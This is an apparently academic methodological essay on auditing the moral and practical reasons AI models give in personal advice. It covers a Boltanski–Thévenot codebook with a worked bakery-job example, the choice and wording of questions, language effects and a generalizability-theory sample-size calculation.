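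The unit of analysis is a claim, defined as "an act made in public". A claim can be a speech, a published report, a comment to a reporter or a demonstration, and a newspaper article usually contains several. For each claim, coders record who makes it, whom it addresses, what form it takes, what it demands and how it justifies the demand. For example, protesters in Seattle demanded that a World Trade Organization meeting be stopped, arguing that free trade would increase inequality. Coders marked their justification "civic +" and "market −" because the protesters appealed to equality and criticised the market. Tenants in Helsinki made a different demand, for a say in decisions about their rents, but their justification received the same two codes.

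Most research on how the media "frame" an issue draws its categories from the texts it studies, so each study has its own. Justifications Analysis instead starts from the six original orders and the ecological one, so researchers can use it to compare countries or debates. An audit also needs fixed categories to compare models with each other and with human advisers.

The method also treats economic arguments as moral ones. In one widely used scheme for coding frames, a moral frame must contain a moral message or refer to morality, God or religious tenets. Studies that use this scheme find few moral frames, even in coverage of asylum seekers. Ylä-Anttila and Luhtakallio object that anyone who prefers a policy because it brings in more money has taken the moral stand that money is a relevant measure of worth. If they are right, a model that tells the 34-year-old to choose the higher salary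 isn't giving neutral, practical advice.

A claim can have several justifications, and they can be combined in more ways than the compromises and denunciations in the original theory. Some speakers in the globalization debate presented one good as the automatic result of another, for instance by saying that demands for rights always follow economic liberalisation. Others put two justifications side by side without relating them, which Ylä-Anttila and Luhtakallio call a coupling. Seven orders allow 42 pairwise compromises and denunciations, and combinations of three bring the total into the hundreds. An audit of advice would rarely have enough text to fill so many categories, so its coders should record only whether a passage joins two orders in a compromise, and which two.

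### What has to change for advice

A passage that gives one reason for or against an option is a better unit for coding than a whole reply or a sentence. A reply can contain ten reasons, and if coders treated it as one claim, a passing phrase about family would count as much as three paragraphs about pay. Even a single sentence often contains two reasons. Coders can test whether two reasons are separate by imagining one of them deleted. In "It pays better, and you would have your weekends free," either half could be deleted and the other would still be a reason, so there are two passages. Many replies end with a summary, and a reason that is only repeated there shouldn't count again.

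Coders should treat "It pays better, so you could help your parents" as one passage and code the consideration that the reason finally rests on, which here is helping the parents. They should assign two codes only if each consideration would still count as a reason without the other.

The recommendation needs its own field, as the demand does in Justifications Analysis. Even experienced coders can confuse a recommendation with the reasons for it. Lonkila, Luhtakallio and colleagues (2021), in *Oikeuttamisverkostot* ("Justification networks"), applied the method to climate coverage in the *New York Times*. In one of their examples, a column by Paul Krugman, he wrote that cutting emissions was affordable and that a climate agreement would probably help the economy recover. They coded it as civic and market, and explained the civic code by his support for the agreement. But the agreement is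 what Krugman recommends, and the reasons in the quoted passage are economic. An auditor would make the same mistake by coding every recommendation to stay in the bakery as domestic, whatever reasons the model gave.

Plus and minus signs are too coarse for advice, because a reply might say "Some people feel a strong duty to a family business" without accepting or dismissing that duty. Coders should record one of three stances towards each consideration. A reply *endorses* a consideration by giving it some weight, even if other reasons outweigh it, and *rejects* it by saying or implying that it should not count. Otherwise, the reply merely *mentions* it. Coders should also note which option each endorsed consideration supports, because a reply can endorse family loyalty and still recommend leaving the business.

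Endorsements and rejections should stay separate in the results. Lonkila and colleagues give the example of a debate with 100 favourable references to the market and 99 critical ones, but only one favourable reference to ecology. Subtracting critical references from favourable ones would give both orders a score of 1, although the market dominates the debate. In their newspaper data, critical references were surprisingly rare, perhaps because people who speak in public usually want to defend something. It is an open question whether models reject considerations more often when they advise someone.

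In another field, coders should mark a reason as echoed if the user's message already mentions the consideration, and as introduced if it doesn't. In the local disputes in Finland, residents defending a district library argued that it cost little each year and that closing it would save the city hardly anything. Ylä-Anttila and Luhtakallio found this startling, since a civic defence of a public library is so easy to think of. They suggest that the residents were arguing on terms the city had set. A user's question can also set the terms. The user in the bakery question mentions that the new job is better paid, so a reply that cites the pay is weaker evidence of the model's defaults than one that brings up the parents' old age.

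### Private advice and public disputes

Lonkila and colleagues stress that Boltanski and Thévenot's account of disputes is not a general theory of society. Someone who asks a chatbot about a job offer may not be in a dispute with anyone.

Thévenot's later work makes this objection more specific. *Governing Life by Standards* (Thévenot, 2009) describes "regimes of engagement", the various ways people commit themselves to the world around them. Public justification is only one of them. In another, *familiar engagement*, people feel at ease in surroundings they have arranged through long use. Boltanski and Thévenot observe that someone's habits in such a place look bizarre to an outsider, and that the person has to tidy up before a newcomer can take over. Bakers have this kind of ease when they know which oven runs hot and can work beside a parent for hours without talking.

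In the *regime of the plan*, people imagine themselves in the future and treat the things around them as means of getting there. Thévenot also describes an *explorative* regime, in which people seek the excitement of discovering something new. The 34-year-old could stay because the bakery feels like home, or leave because of a plan to buy a house by 40. Both reasons are understandable, but neither depends on a standard for how people in general should be ranked.

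Affection can also stop people from asking each other for justification. Boltanski and Thévenot describe relationships in which people actively avoid keeping track of what each has done, until one of them looks back and thinks of the 20 years they spent making the photocopies or washing the dishes. A model's advice could trigger such a change. Writing "You have given that shop twelve years of early mornings" encourages the user to start counting work that had until then been part of family life.

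These objections apply most strongly to coding what users feel or why they finally decide. An audit codes what the model writes. A model that knows the user only from a short message cannot rely on the shared habits that let family members understand each other without explanation, so it has to give reasons that a stranger could follow. Even the sentence "You would miss the smell of bread at four in the morning" turns a familiar attachment into a consideration that anyone can weigh.

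This reply does not work for plans, though. Boltanski and Thévenot point out that ordinary language is enough to follow a plan, and that people turn to general principles only when something goes wrong and a dispute grows. "If you want to buy a house by 40, take the job" makes sense to any reader without appealing to a common good. Much of the advice people get from models may well be of this kind. If the codebook contained only orders of worth, coders would have to force such passages into the market or industrial order. It therefore needs a separate code for *prudential* reasons, which concern the user's own goals and interests.

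The theory fits better when other people have a stake in the decision. Lonkila and colleagues imagine a committee choosing a professor of sociology. One candidate has raised 10 million euros in five years, another is a star who has published nothing important lately, and a third is an old colleague whom the whole department knows. The argument for each candidate has the same form as advice, "Choose this person, because …", but the committee members have to convince one another. If the 34-year-old has to convince two parents, the reasons a model offered in private can also become arguments in a dispute, and the parents can challenge them.

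### When higher pay is only higher pay

"You will earn more" is probably the hardest common phrase to code. *Remarks on the Nature of Justification* (Susen, 2017) defines justification as any act of giving reasons for the validity, legitimacy or defensibility of an action, a belief or a social arrangement, so the phrase clearly qualifies. Boltanski and Thévenot require reasons that a speaker could defend in front of any newcomer, and they exclude arrangements that merely happen to suit the people involved. The parents would understand "I will earn more", but they could ask why that should settle the matter. Their child would then need a further argument, such as the market-order argument that people should work where others value their work most.

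The case for skipping this step and coding every reason about money as market is stronger for public policy than for individuals. Ylä-Anttila and Luhtakallio come close to coding this way when they describe market worth as measured simply by money. Their argument that economic reasons are moral ones is convincing for public policy, because a city imposes its standard on everybody whether it closes the cheaper or the more expensive of two day-care centres. But an individual can want a higher salary without believing that salaries show what people are worth.

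Their market code is also broader than the original market order. The argument that small day-care units cost less could be about price or equally about efficient organisation, which is an industrial concern.

The philosopher Axel Honneth gives a reason to be wary of the narrow reading as well. In the conversation *Sociology of Critique or Critical Theory?* (Boltanski, Honneth and Celikates, 2014), he says that trade unions now express their demands mostly in terms of interests and pay, although the workers' expectations behind these demands are moral. Similarly, "You will earn more" might be short for "You deserve better than this." But coders can't reliably tell whether it is, and if they were allowed to add the missing moral claim, they would soon be coding their own assumptions. They should code a claim about what the user deserves only when the reply contains one.

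Since neither reading is clearly right, the codebook should support a strict rule and a loose one. Under the strict rule, a passage counts as market only if it treats price or demand as a measure of worth, and as industrial only if it treats efficiency, expertise or reliable performance as one. For example, "The offer shows what your work is worth" counts as market, but "You will earn more" doesn't. Under the loose rule, any reason about money counts as market, and any reason about skills or performance counts as industrial.

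Coders can get both counts in one pass. They apply the strict rule and tag prudential passages about money or competence, and the loose count then adds the tagged passages to the relevant order. Suppose coders find 200 endorsed reasons, of which 14 are market reasons and 46 are prudential reasons about money. The market share is 7% under the strict rule and 30% under the loose one. A market share that is high only under the loose rule shows that the model often talks about money, but not that it argues from market worth.

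The other orders need an equally demanding test. "You would miss working with your mother" is as personal as "You would earn more." If coders accepted the first as domestic but excluded the second, the strict count would overstate how often the model appeals to family duty. A reason is domestic only if it rests, explicitly or implicitly, on a personal tie or a tradition that creates a duty or gives somebody a standing that others should respect.

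### Well-being, boundaries and autonomy

Advice columns and chatbots tell people to set healthy boundaries, protect their well-being and remember that it is their life. Some of this advice belongs to an order once it is spelled out. A warning that exhausted people make mistakes at the ovens is industrial, an appeal to a right that everyone has is civic, and a call to be true to an inner calling is inspired. But a coder would have to read a good deal into "You deserve to be happy" to fit it into any of these orders.

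Honneth's criticism of the theory helps explain the gap. He argues that all the orders measure achievement, since each describes a way of earning social esteem, and that they leave out love and respect, which follow different principles. People don't normally love a parent for ranking high by some public standard, and they owe a stranger basic respect whatever the stranger has achieved. Boltanski, one of the theory's founders, accepts the criticism. He says he wrote a book on love immediately after *On Justification* so that readers wouldn't mistake the theory for a complete description of the social world. A codebook that covered only the orders would therefore omit love and respect.

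Autonomy raises a further problem. Thévenot groups it with choice, contracts, projects and enlightened consent, all of which presuppose someone who can make and follow a plan. *La sociologie au fond du tiroir*, a French review of his work on these regimes, likewise describes the person in the regime of the plan as seeking autonomy but, paradoxically, depending on the surroundings to achieve it. Thévenot thinks the present insistence on autonomy pushes aside arguments about the common good and damages people's familiar attachments.

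If he is right, "Do what is right for you" is far from neutral, because it presents the bakery as one of several options for an individual to assess, when the 34-year-old may have experienced it as the place where the family lives and works. Developers might consider such a sentence the safest advice a model can give. An audit that ignored it could miss one of the model's most common defaults.

The codebook therefore needs a code for *care or well-being*, with tags for three kinds of reason. "Care" marks concern for the needs of particular people, "well-being" marks the user's own health or feelings, and "autonomy" marks the user's freedom to choose. Ylä-Anttila and Luhtakallio similarly split civic justifications about globalization into those about democracy and those about equality. Because the tags stay in the data, an auditor who agrees with Thévenot can later count autonomy as prudential,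 and one who agrees with Honneth can keep care separate.

Well-being might be becoming an order of worth. Boltanski and Thévenot allow for new orders, and some talk about mental health already has part of the required structure. It ranks ways of living as more or less healthy, and it sometimes links the individual's state to a common good, as in "You can't look after anyone else if you are exhausted." Coding could show whether models often argue like this, so there is no need to add well-being to the list of orders in advance.

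Some sentences about autonomy, such as "Only you can decide," give no reason to leave or to stay, so coders should not count them as reasons. If a reply contains nothing firmer, coders should record in the recommendation field that the model declined to recommend an option.

### A list with a history

Honneth also objects that *On Justification* assumes the classics of political philosophy have already formulated every possible principle of justification. He would instead trace how modern societies came to distinguish different kinds of moral claim. Boltanski and Thévenot also used fieldwork and handbooks, so the criticism is somewhat too sweeping, but most of their material was French. Lonkila and colleagues remark that it would be a small miracle if people outside Western political cultures used no other kinds of justification. Ylä-Anttila and Luhtakallio also advise caution with non-Western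 material and see no reason why there should be only seven categories.

Even where the categories fit, they can hide differences. Civic justifications in the Finnish disputes mostly concerned laws and agreements, while the French ones emphasised solidarity, equality and participation. An auditor who found the same share of civic justifications in a model's Finnish and French advice might wrongly conclude that the model justified its advice the same way in both languages. Quoting typical passages alongside the numbers would reduce this risk.

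Ylä-Anttila and Luhtakallio left out the project-based order because they considered it a special case that doesn't quite follow the pattern of the original six. That is reasonable for studying globalization or city politics, but a codebook for career advice should include the order. An auditor who shares their doubts can report the project-based passages separately.

The best defence of a fixed list is that coders can find out where it fails. When a reason fits none of the codes, they should describe it in a few words. If many of these descriptions are alike, the list probably lacks a category. Suppose a common reason in one language's replies is that a child who leaves will bring shame on dead grandparents. Coders might first file this under "domestic", but if obligations to the dead kept appearing in the descriptions, the auditor would have grounds to add a code, or at least a tag.

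Lonkila and colleagues recommend moving back and forth between the categories and the material in this way, and staying open to new categories. An auditor should finish revising the categories on a trial batch of replies before counting, because changing them during the count could unintentionally fit them to the expected result. Coders who have just learned a list of orders also tend to see those orders everywhere. As a check, someone who doesn't know the theory could describe the reasons in a sample of replies in their own words, and the auditor could then see which descriptions match nothing in the codebook.

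### The codebook

The table gives a short version of the rules. Lonkila and colleagues report a 22-page codebook for a study of climate coverage in five countries, and that codebook also covered speakers and addressees. An actual audit would need many more examples than fit here.

| Code | Include | Exclude |
|---|---|---|
| Inspired | A calling, creativity or inner conviction that counts whatever others think | "You would enjoy it" (care or well-being) |
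| Domestic | A duty, trust or standing that comes from personal ties or tradition | The word "family" by itself; missing someone's company (care or well-being) |
| Fame | Recognition by a wide public | Esteem among people who know the user personally (domestic) |
| Civic | Equal rights, rules that bind everyone, solidarity, the general interest | The user's freedom to choose, with no claim about everyone's rights (care or well-being) |
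| Market | Price or demand as a measure of what work or a business is worth | Pay as an advantage for the user (prudential, tag "money") |
| Industrial | Efficiency, expertise or reliable performance as a measure of worth | Skills as an asset in the user's career (prudential, tag "competence") |
| Ecological | Protecting nature because it has value in itself | Saving fuel only to cut costs (code the reason for cutting costs) |
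| Project-based | Making connections, adapting and moving between projects as a measure of worth | One contact who could help the user find a job (prudential) |
| Prudential | The user's own goals or interests; tags "money", "competence" and "other" | Any passage that gives a standard others could be asked to accept |
| Care or well-being | People's needs, health or feelings, or the user's freedom to choose; tags "care", "well-being" and "autonomy" | Duties to relatives (domestic); rights that everyone has (civic) |
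| None | A reason that fits no other code, with a short description | Disclaimers, and facts that support no option |

Coders give each passage one code, or two if it is a compromise. They then record the stance, which option the reason supports, and whether the model introduced or echoed the consideration. They record the recommendation once per reply. If a passage's wording clearly states an order's standard, the code for that order takes precedence over the prudential and well-being codes.

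Keyword lists can't replace these rules. Boltanski notes in the conversation with Honneth that words such as "just" and "fair" can mean very different things in different orders of worth. A "fair" salary could be the going rate (market), the same pay as everyone else in the same post (civic) or pay in proportion to output (industrial). The coder has to read on to find out which meaning applies.

### A reply coded line by line

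Suppose the 34-year-old asks about the job and receives the following invented five-sentence reply. It recommends leaving in the first sentence and softens that recommendation in the last, without withdrawing it.

| Sentence | Code | Stance | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. "I would take the logistics job, since it pays better than the bakery can." | Prudential (money) | Endorsed | Echoed |
| 2. "If you are good at planning, that skill is going to waste behind a counter." | Industrial | Endorsed | Introduced |
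| 3. "Your parents built the business over decades, and you do owe them some loyalty for that." | Domestic | Endorsed | Introduced |
| 4. "Still, don't let guilt about the family hold you back, because you need to look after yourself too." | Domestic | Rejected | Introduced |
| | Care or well-being (well-being) | Endorsed | Introduced |
| 5. "In the end, only you can decide what is right for you." | No reason | – | – |

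Sentence 1 is prudential because it treats the pay as an advantage, not as a measure of anything. The user had already mentioned the pay, so the model only echoed the point. Sentence 3 endorses a reason for staying even though the reply recommends leaving, so the stance and the option supported need separate fields. The reply contains both an industrial and a domestic reason but doesn't join them, so there is no compromise. Sentence 5 gives no reason for either option.

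Two competent coders could easily disagree about sentence 2. The table lists it as industrial because "going to waste" suggests that a productive ability is not producing what it could, which a stranger might regret as much as the user. A second coder could answer that the sentence mentions no output and no one else who would benefit, so the loss is to the user's own career and the passage is prudential, with the tag "competence". The sentence would have been easier to code if it had compared results, for example by saying that the skill would achieve more in a large operation. A rule that industrial passages must mention a result would settle the disagreement, but it would exclude some reasons that most readers would recognise as industrial.

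The table lists sentence 4 as a rejection of the domestic order, since the reply tells the user not to let the family stand in the way. The other coder might point out that guilt is a feeling, and that a person can honour a duty without acting from guilt. Sentence 3 says that the user owes the parents some loyalty, and nothing in sentence 4 explicitly takes this back, so this coder would record only a mention of the domestic order. The disagreement doesn't change the number of endorsed reasons, but it does affect whether the model is described as bringing up family loyalty in order to dismiss it or as letting that loyalty stand. Nothing in the user's question suggested guilt.

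The reply has four endorsed reasons. Under the strict rule, two of them appeal to an order of worth if sentence 2 is coded as industrial, but only one does if it is coded as prudential. Under the loose rule, both coders count three, because the reason about pay counts as market and sentence 2 counts as industrial on either reading. The choice of rule can therefore change the count more than the disagreement between the coders does, so an auditor should report the count under each rule.

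Coders should record their codes separately before discussing them. If they recorded only the codes they settled on after discussion, the auditor could not calculate how often they had agreed independently or tell how often the rules had allowed two answers.

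## Choosing the advice questions and testing their wording

An auditor who asks a model mostly about job offers and salaries will collect mostly reasons about money, even if the model gives other kinds of reasons on other topics. In *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?*, Samway, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2025) show how much the choice of question can matter. They gave a wide range of models 640 short dilemmas in which a self-driving car's brakes fail and the model has to choose whom to save. Another model sorted the reasons into consequentialist ones, which appeal to outcomes such as the number of lives saved, and deontological ones, which appeal to duties, rights or fairness. When the models reasoned before choosing, about 68% of their reasons were consequentialist in dilemmas that contrasted ages, but only about 43% were in dilemmas that contrasted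 genders, even though the models and instructions were the same.

Everyday requests for advice also differ by topic. Chen, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Growth First, Care Second?*, had GPT-4o name the main value behind each option in 5,728 dilemmas from four Reddit advice forums. The most common conflict was between stability and growth in the career forum, and between security and connection in the friendship forum. When three models chose between the options, they picked those linked to exploration and growth significantly more often in the career forum than in the women's advice forum. The women's forum supplied 54% of the posts and the friendship forum only 8%, so an average over all posts would mostly reflect how the models handle the women's forum.

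### Leaving several reasons open

The bakery question also has this problem because it mentions the better pay. One remedy is to remove that detail: "I work in my family's bakery, and a logistics company has offered me a job. Should I take it?" Any argument from pay would then count as introduced by the model. But few people who want advice write so little, and a model may guess at the missing facts or ask for them instead of answering.

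Alternatively, the auditor can add details that support other considerations, such as that the parents are close to retirement, the user is good at planning, and the bakery is the last one in the village. A sparse question shows which reasons a model brings up, while a detailed one shows which it picks from those the question supplies. An audit should include both kinds and report their results separately.

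The questions in this table are invented. Each leaves room for several of the codebook's categories.

| Area | Question | Some reasons it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Work | "The colleague who trained me keeps making mistakes. Should I tell our manager?" | Loyalty to a mentor (domestic), reliable work (industrial), the same rules for everyone (civic) |
| Family | "My brother wants to move back in with our mother. Should I object?" | Family duty (domestic), her needs (care), equal treatment of siblings (civic) |
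| Money | "I inherited my aunt's house. Should I sell it or let my cousin rent it?" | What the house is worth to buyers (market), family ties (domestic), the user's finances (prudential) |
| Community | "Should our village sell its old hall or raise money to repair it?" | A place open to all (civic), tradition (domestic), running costs (industrial) |
| Health | "My doctor wants me to slow down. Should I stop conducting the youth orchestra?" | A calling (inspired), the user's health (well-being), a public reputation (fame) |

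The auditor could test a draft question by asking a few people who don't know the theory to write advice on it. If nearly all of them give the same kind of reason, the question probably invites that reason. The auditor should still keep some of these questions, because some ordinary problems have one obvious consideration, and leaving them out would make human advice look more varied than it is.

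The auditor should also avoid selecting questions because models answer them differently. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (Anand, 2026) screened benchmark questions this way, and in a small pilot the variance between AI systems rose from 0.0027 to 0.6958. This screening helps when the aim is to rank systems, but in an audit of ordinary advice it would exaggerate the differences between models.

A set with equal numbers of questions from each area also won't match what people ask. The University of Michigan's *People are asking AI models for life advice. Is that prudent?* reports that Anthropic sampled one million Claude conversations and found that about 6% sought personal guidance. Of those, 27% concerned health and wellness, 26% careers, 12% relationships and 11% personal finance. In *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026), health (20.8%) and finance (15.7%) were the most frequent topics when people used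 ChatGPT as an adviser. Equal numbers are better for comparing areas, while real proportions are better for estimating what users read. An auditor who keeps each area's results separate can do both.

### Real posts, benchmark dilemmas and written scenarios

Real posts describe people's problems in their own words and often come with human replies. *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice* (2026) used 1,280 Reddit situations from 14 contexts to compare three models' responses with replies that Reddit users had favoured. The human advisers varied between support, challenge and practical help, while the models nearly always reassured. The study compared styles of advice, but an audit of reasons could use the same kind of material.

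Posts also have drawbacks. People who write at length have usually given their own reasons already, so a model can repeat them. A model may also have seen the thread in training, so newer models have to be tested on newer posts. For this reason, *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026) tested somewhat older models on posts from January to March 2025.

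The source of the questions also affects which kinds of advice an audit covers. Won and Hu (2026), in *Personas Differ from Native-Language Generation*, took the top 150 questions on each of four topics (work, friends, relationships and family) from a forum about interpersonal skills. This balanced the topics, but every question was about getting along with someone, so the sample probably included few questions about matters such as mortgages.

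Benchmark dilemmas make it easy to compare results across studies, but their writers have already chosen the options and often the value each one represents. *Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?* (2026) added two options to dilemmas that had offered only two, and the values behind the chosen options shifted for both people and models. In dilemmas where the model acted as an adviser, its choices moved away from freedom much more sharply than people's did. An auditor using only the two-option versions would have attributed the earlier emphasis on freedom to the model, when it depended partly on the missing alternatives.

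Scenarios written for the audit give the most control, but an author who knows the theory may write one question for the market order, one for the domestic order and so on, and then find every order in the replies. It is reasonable to start from recent forum posts, have someone who hasn't read the codebook shorten and anonymise them, and write scenarios only for areas that the forums neglect. If posts and written scenarios produce clearly different profiles, the auditor should report both rather than averaging them.

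### Rewording the question

A paraphrase should change the words without adding or removing anything that could serve as a reason. "Should I accept the offer?" and "Do you think I should take the job?" are paraphrases, but "Would it be selfish to leave?" is not, because it adds an accusation. Kishore (2026), in *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, similarly treats a version of text-rating instructions that adds a criterion as a different instrument. Kishore recommends using six to ten paraphrases and having two experts confirm that they are equivalent before any data is collected, and warns that near-identical paraphrases hide the variation they are meant to reveal.

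Van Nuenen and Sachdeva ran the largest recent test on everyday dilemmas. They collected 2,939 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong, had one model rewrite them, and had four others decide who was at fault. Small edits, such as adding a remark about the weather, changed 7.5% of verdicts. This is no more than noise, since the models gave inconsistent verdicts on 4–13% of the dilemmas even when the text stayed the same. Retelling the story from a different point of view changed 24.3% of verdicts, although two reviewers who checked 100 rewritten dilemmas found that all of them kept the central conflict. An auditor should therefore keep the questions in the first person, as users write them.

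In one post, a man asked whether he was wrong to question his girlfriend's decision to drink caffeinated tea, which makes her anxious. When van Nuenen and Sachdeva replaced his closing question with "I don't think I did anything wrong here," three of the four models changed their verdict from nobody at fault to him at fault. DeepSeek's explanation was that he should have respected her autonomy. A changed verdict presumably comes with different reasons, but reasons can also change while the verdict stays the same, so these percentages don't show how stable a profile of reasons would be.

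Wording affects some tasks much more than others. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) rewrote a scenario about insider trading while keeping the decision and its trade-offs constant. Changes to wording and sentence structure alone shifted DeepSeek V3.1's rate of violations by up to 49.5 percentage points. By contrast, Huang and colleagues turned Reddit requests into multiple-choice questions and found that five versions of the prompt barely affected which values the models chose. The standard deviation across versions was 2.5% of the mean, compared with 9.3% for a values questionnaire. No published study appears to have measured how paraphrase changes the kinds of reasons that current models give in free advice, so auditors can't rely on an existing estimate.

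The order of options needs the same treatment. When Chen and colleagues reversed the two options, about 92.5% of the models' choices stayed the same, a much better result than Wasson and colleagues obtained with pairs of moral violations. Still, it is easy to ask about "staying or leaving" in half the prompts and "leaving or staying" in the other half.

Information about who is asking can be a good reason for different advice. People's own moral judgments vary with context. In a survey reported in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026), people chose to break a rule about 57% of the time, and changing the relationships in the scenario raised this by about 12 points. Similarly, a model isn't erratic if it mentions parents' needs more often when the user lives with them. The main set should leave out details such as age and nationality where the question makes sense without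 them, and a separate experiment can add them one at a time.

*Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (2026) distinguishes between telling a model that the user is from Japan, asking it to answer as a Japanese person, and asking it to predict what a Japanese person would say. Such an experiment needs this distinction because only the first concerns the advice a user would get.

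### The instructions around the question

Developers can give a model instructions that users don't see, known as a system prompt. *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles* (2026) uses one that describes a "supportive, practical, and logically rigorous advisor" who picks a side in two to four "action-oriented" sentences. This suits an experiment that needs clear recommendations, but in an audit, "practical" and "action-oriented" would favour reasons about efficiency and personal goals, and four sentences would leave little room for other reasons. The simplest baseline is to use no system prompt, but most people use models through products that have one, so the auditor should also test at least one such product.

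Even careful wording can favour certain reasons. In *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models*, Huang, Kwak and An (2026) had models reason in four steps and kept words such as "duties", "consequences" and "virtues" out of the instructions. At the third step, which asked for an evaluation "from multiple perspectives", utilitarian reasons came first in all three models they analysed. They acknowledge that the phrase may invite cost-benefit analysis. Asking for "pros and cons" in a career question could easily have the same effect.

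Making a model choose from a list affects its moral verdicts, as it does its questionnaire answers. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva normally asked models for one of a few verdicts, followed by an explanation. Moving the same instructions into the system prompt changed 22.5% of verdicts, and asking for the explanation first changed 22.8%. When they removed the instructions and let the models reply freely, 55% of verdicts changed. Some of that change comes from errors in sorting the free replies into verdicts, since two people who sorted a sample agreed on only 66.1% of them. But the models also became much gentler, with the share of verdicts that blamed only the poster falling from 38.2% to 9.2%. An audit that forced a choice would make models seem harsher than they are with users, so free replies should be the standard format.

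Samway and colleagues ran the most direct test of whether models give different reasons before a decision than after it. The models either reasoned step by step and then chose whom to save, or chose first and explained afterwards. Consequentialist reasons made up about 53% of those given before the decision and 62% of those given after it. The earlier reasoning was therefore almost evenly split on average, although Samway and colleagues describe it as tending towards deontology.

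Models that reasoned first also made different choices, saving 79% of the extra lives they could have saved by choosing the larger group, compared with 64% for models that decided first. Some of the difference in their reasons may therefore come from defending different choices. Dilemmas about crashing cars also differ greatly from requests for career advice.

The prompt should not specify whether the recommendation or the reasons come first, and the auditor should record which order the model uses. The auditor should also keep constant whether the model deliberates before it replies, and report that setting. In five of the six pairs that Samway and colleagues compared, the model trained to deliberate gave more consequentialist reasons than the most similar model without that training.

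Advice often continues over several turns, and by the second turn the user has usually supplied new reasons. If the 34-year-old replies "But my parents need me," any later mention of the parents repeats the user's reason. The main count should therefore use the model's first reply. A fixed follow-up such as "Can you say more about why?" would show whether the model gives further reasons when asked. Earlier conversation may also influence the answer. *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (2026) examines a version of this by placing emotional but irrelevant text before moral dilemmas. Unless the auditor wants to study such effects, every question should start a new conversation with any memory feature switched off.

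### Changing the language

The language of a question could affect the recommendation, the reasons or both. Farid, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *One Model, Many Morals*, gave 13 models moral dilemmas in Arabic, Chinese, English, Hindi, Russian and Spanish. The models' judgments varied widely across languages. On dilemmas that native speakers of each language had judged, the models' agreement with those speakers ranged from 0.75 in English to 0.32 in Hindi, on a scale from 0 to 1.

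The reasons varied less. Farid and colleagues analysed them for only one model, Qwen3.5-27B, and found that utilitarian reasoning dominated in every language except Hindi, where reasoning from duty came first. A machine coder assigned the ethical theories, and in a check of 20 replies per language its error was twice as large in Hindi as in English, so coding errors may partly explain the exception. Broad categories such as "utilitarian" could also hide differences that orders of worth would show, since the outcome valued can be a higher price, a smoother-running business or a happier family.

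*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) found a much stronger effect on the reasons models gave. Nine models advised a fictional nuclear power in a strategy game, with 30 runs for each combination of model, scenario and language. The prompt never mentioned civilians, suffering or ethics. In the scenario where the country was already winning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 used moral vocabulary in 80% of its Japanese runs and 93% of its French runs, but in 43% of its English runs. It launched nuclear weapons in 40% of the English runs and in none of the Japanese or French runs.

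Touchent chose the moral keywords after reading the models' reasoning and used a separate list for each language, so the percentages aren't strictly comparable. The effect on launches also depended on the model, and five of the nine launched in most runs in every language. The results are still good evidence that translating a prompt can lead a model to give reasons that neither version contains. If something similar happens with personal advice, a model could have one default in English and another in Japanese.

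A follow-up experiment separated the language of the prompt from the language of the reasoning. With an English prompt, Claude Sonnet launched in 93% of runs when told to reason in English and in 37% when told to reason in Japanese. Touchent also noticed that adding the instruction to reason in English raised the launch rate from 40% to 93%. An auditor who adds such an instruction to keep the language constant may change the result far more than a difference in language would have.

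Asking a model to play a native speaker in English is no substitute for asking it in that speaker's language. Won and Hu put 600 advice questions to eight models, which answered either in one of 12 languages other than English or in English as a "native speaker" of that language. The role-played answers used more words of warmth and belonging than the answers in the other languages, but their advice was less concrete and less attentive to the other person's feelings.

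An audit in Korean therefore needs Korean questions. Won and Hu generated 32 candidate translations of each question and translated every candidate back into English four times to see how well it kept the meaning. A native speaker should also check whether the final version hints at a particular reason. Coders should read the replies in the original language, because translation can make the words they classify less precise. For example, the most frequent moral term in Touchent's Japanese data was *dōgi*, a word for moral duty with Confucian overtones that the English word "moral" lacks.

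### How many wordings, questions and samples

Generalizability theory, a method from educational measurement, can help an auditor decide how to divide a limited number of replies. It separates variation that reflects real differences between models from variation that comes from the way the auditor measured them. For a model's share of one code, such as market, the coefficient is

G = σ²(model) / [ σ²(model) + σ²(model × wording)/n_w + σ²(model × question)/n_q + σ²(residual)/(n_w n_q n_s) ]

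Here n_w is the number of wordings, n_q the number of questions and n_s the number of replies sampled for each wording of each question. The first variance measures how much models differ in their average share. The second measures how much the effect of wording varies between models, and the third does the same for the effect of the question. The residual contains the remaining variation, including differences between repeated replies. G is 1 if the measured differences between models are entirely real and 0 if they are entirely error.

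Suppose the four variances are 0.010, 0.006, 0.040 and 0.100. These numbers are invented. The first would mean that models' true market shares have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. With 50 questions, one wording and one sample each, G = 0.010 / (0.010 + 0.006 + 0.0008 + 0.002) = 0.53. Six wordings raise it to 0.82. That takes six times as many replies, but spending them in other ways would help far less:

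| Wordings | Questions | Samples of each | Replies per model | G |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 1 | 50 | 0.53 |
| 1 | 50 | 6 | 300 | 0.58 |
| 1 | 300 | 1 | 300 | 0.61 |
| 6 | 50 | 1 | 300 | 0.82 |

With a single wording, G cannot exceed 0.010/0.016, or 0.625, because adding questions or samples does not reduce the model-by-wording term. Anand found a similar ceiling in benchmarks where one AI judge scores the answers. On MT-Bench, for example, no number of questions could raise the coefficient to 0.8 with a single judge.

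Anand also gives a formula, 1.96 × √(2 × error variance), for the smallest difference between two systems that a design can reliably detect. In the invented example, two models' market shares would have to differ by about 26 percentage points for the design to detect the difference reliably with one wording, and by about 13 points with six.

Testing extra wordings doesn't always help much. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) found that models' accuracy on a multiple-choice exam ranged only from 83.9% to 85.3% across four wordings, and that most of the uncertainty came from the choice of questions. Messing recommends running a small pilot to find the main sources of variance. For an audit, the pilot could use ten questions, each in six wordings, with three samples per wording.

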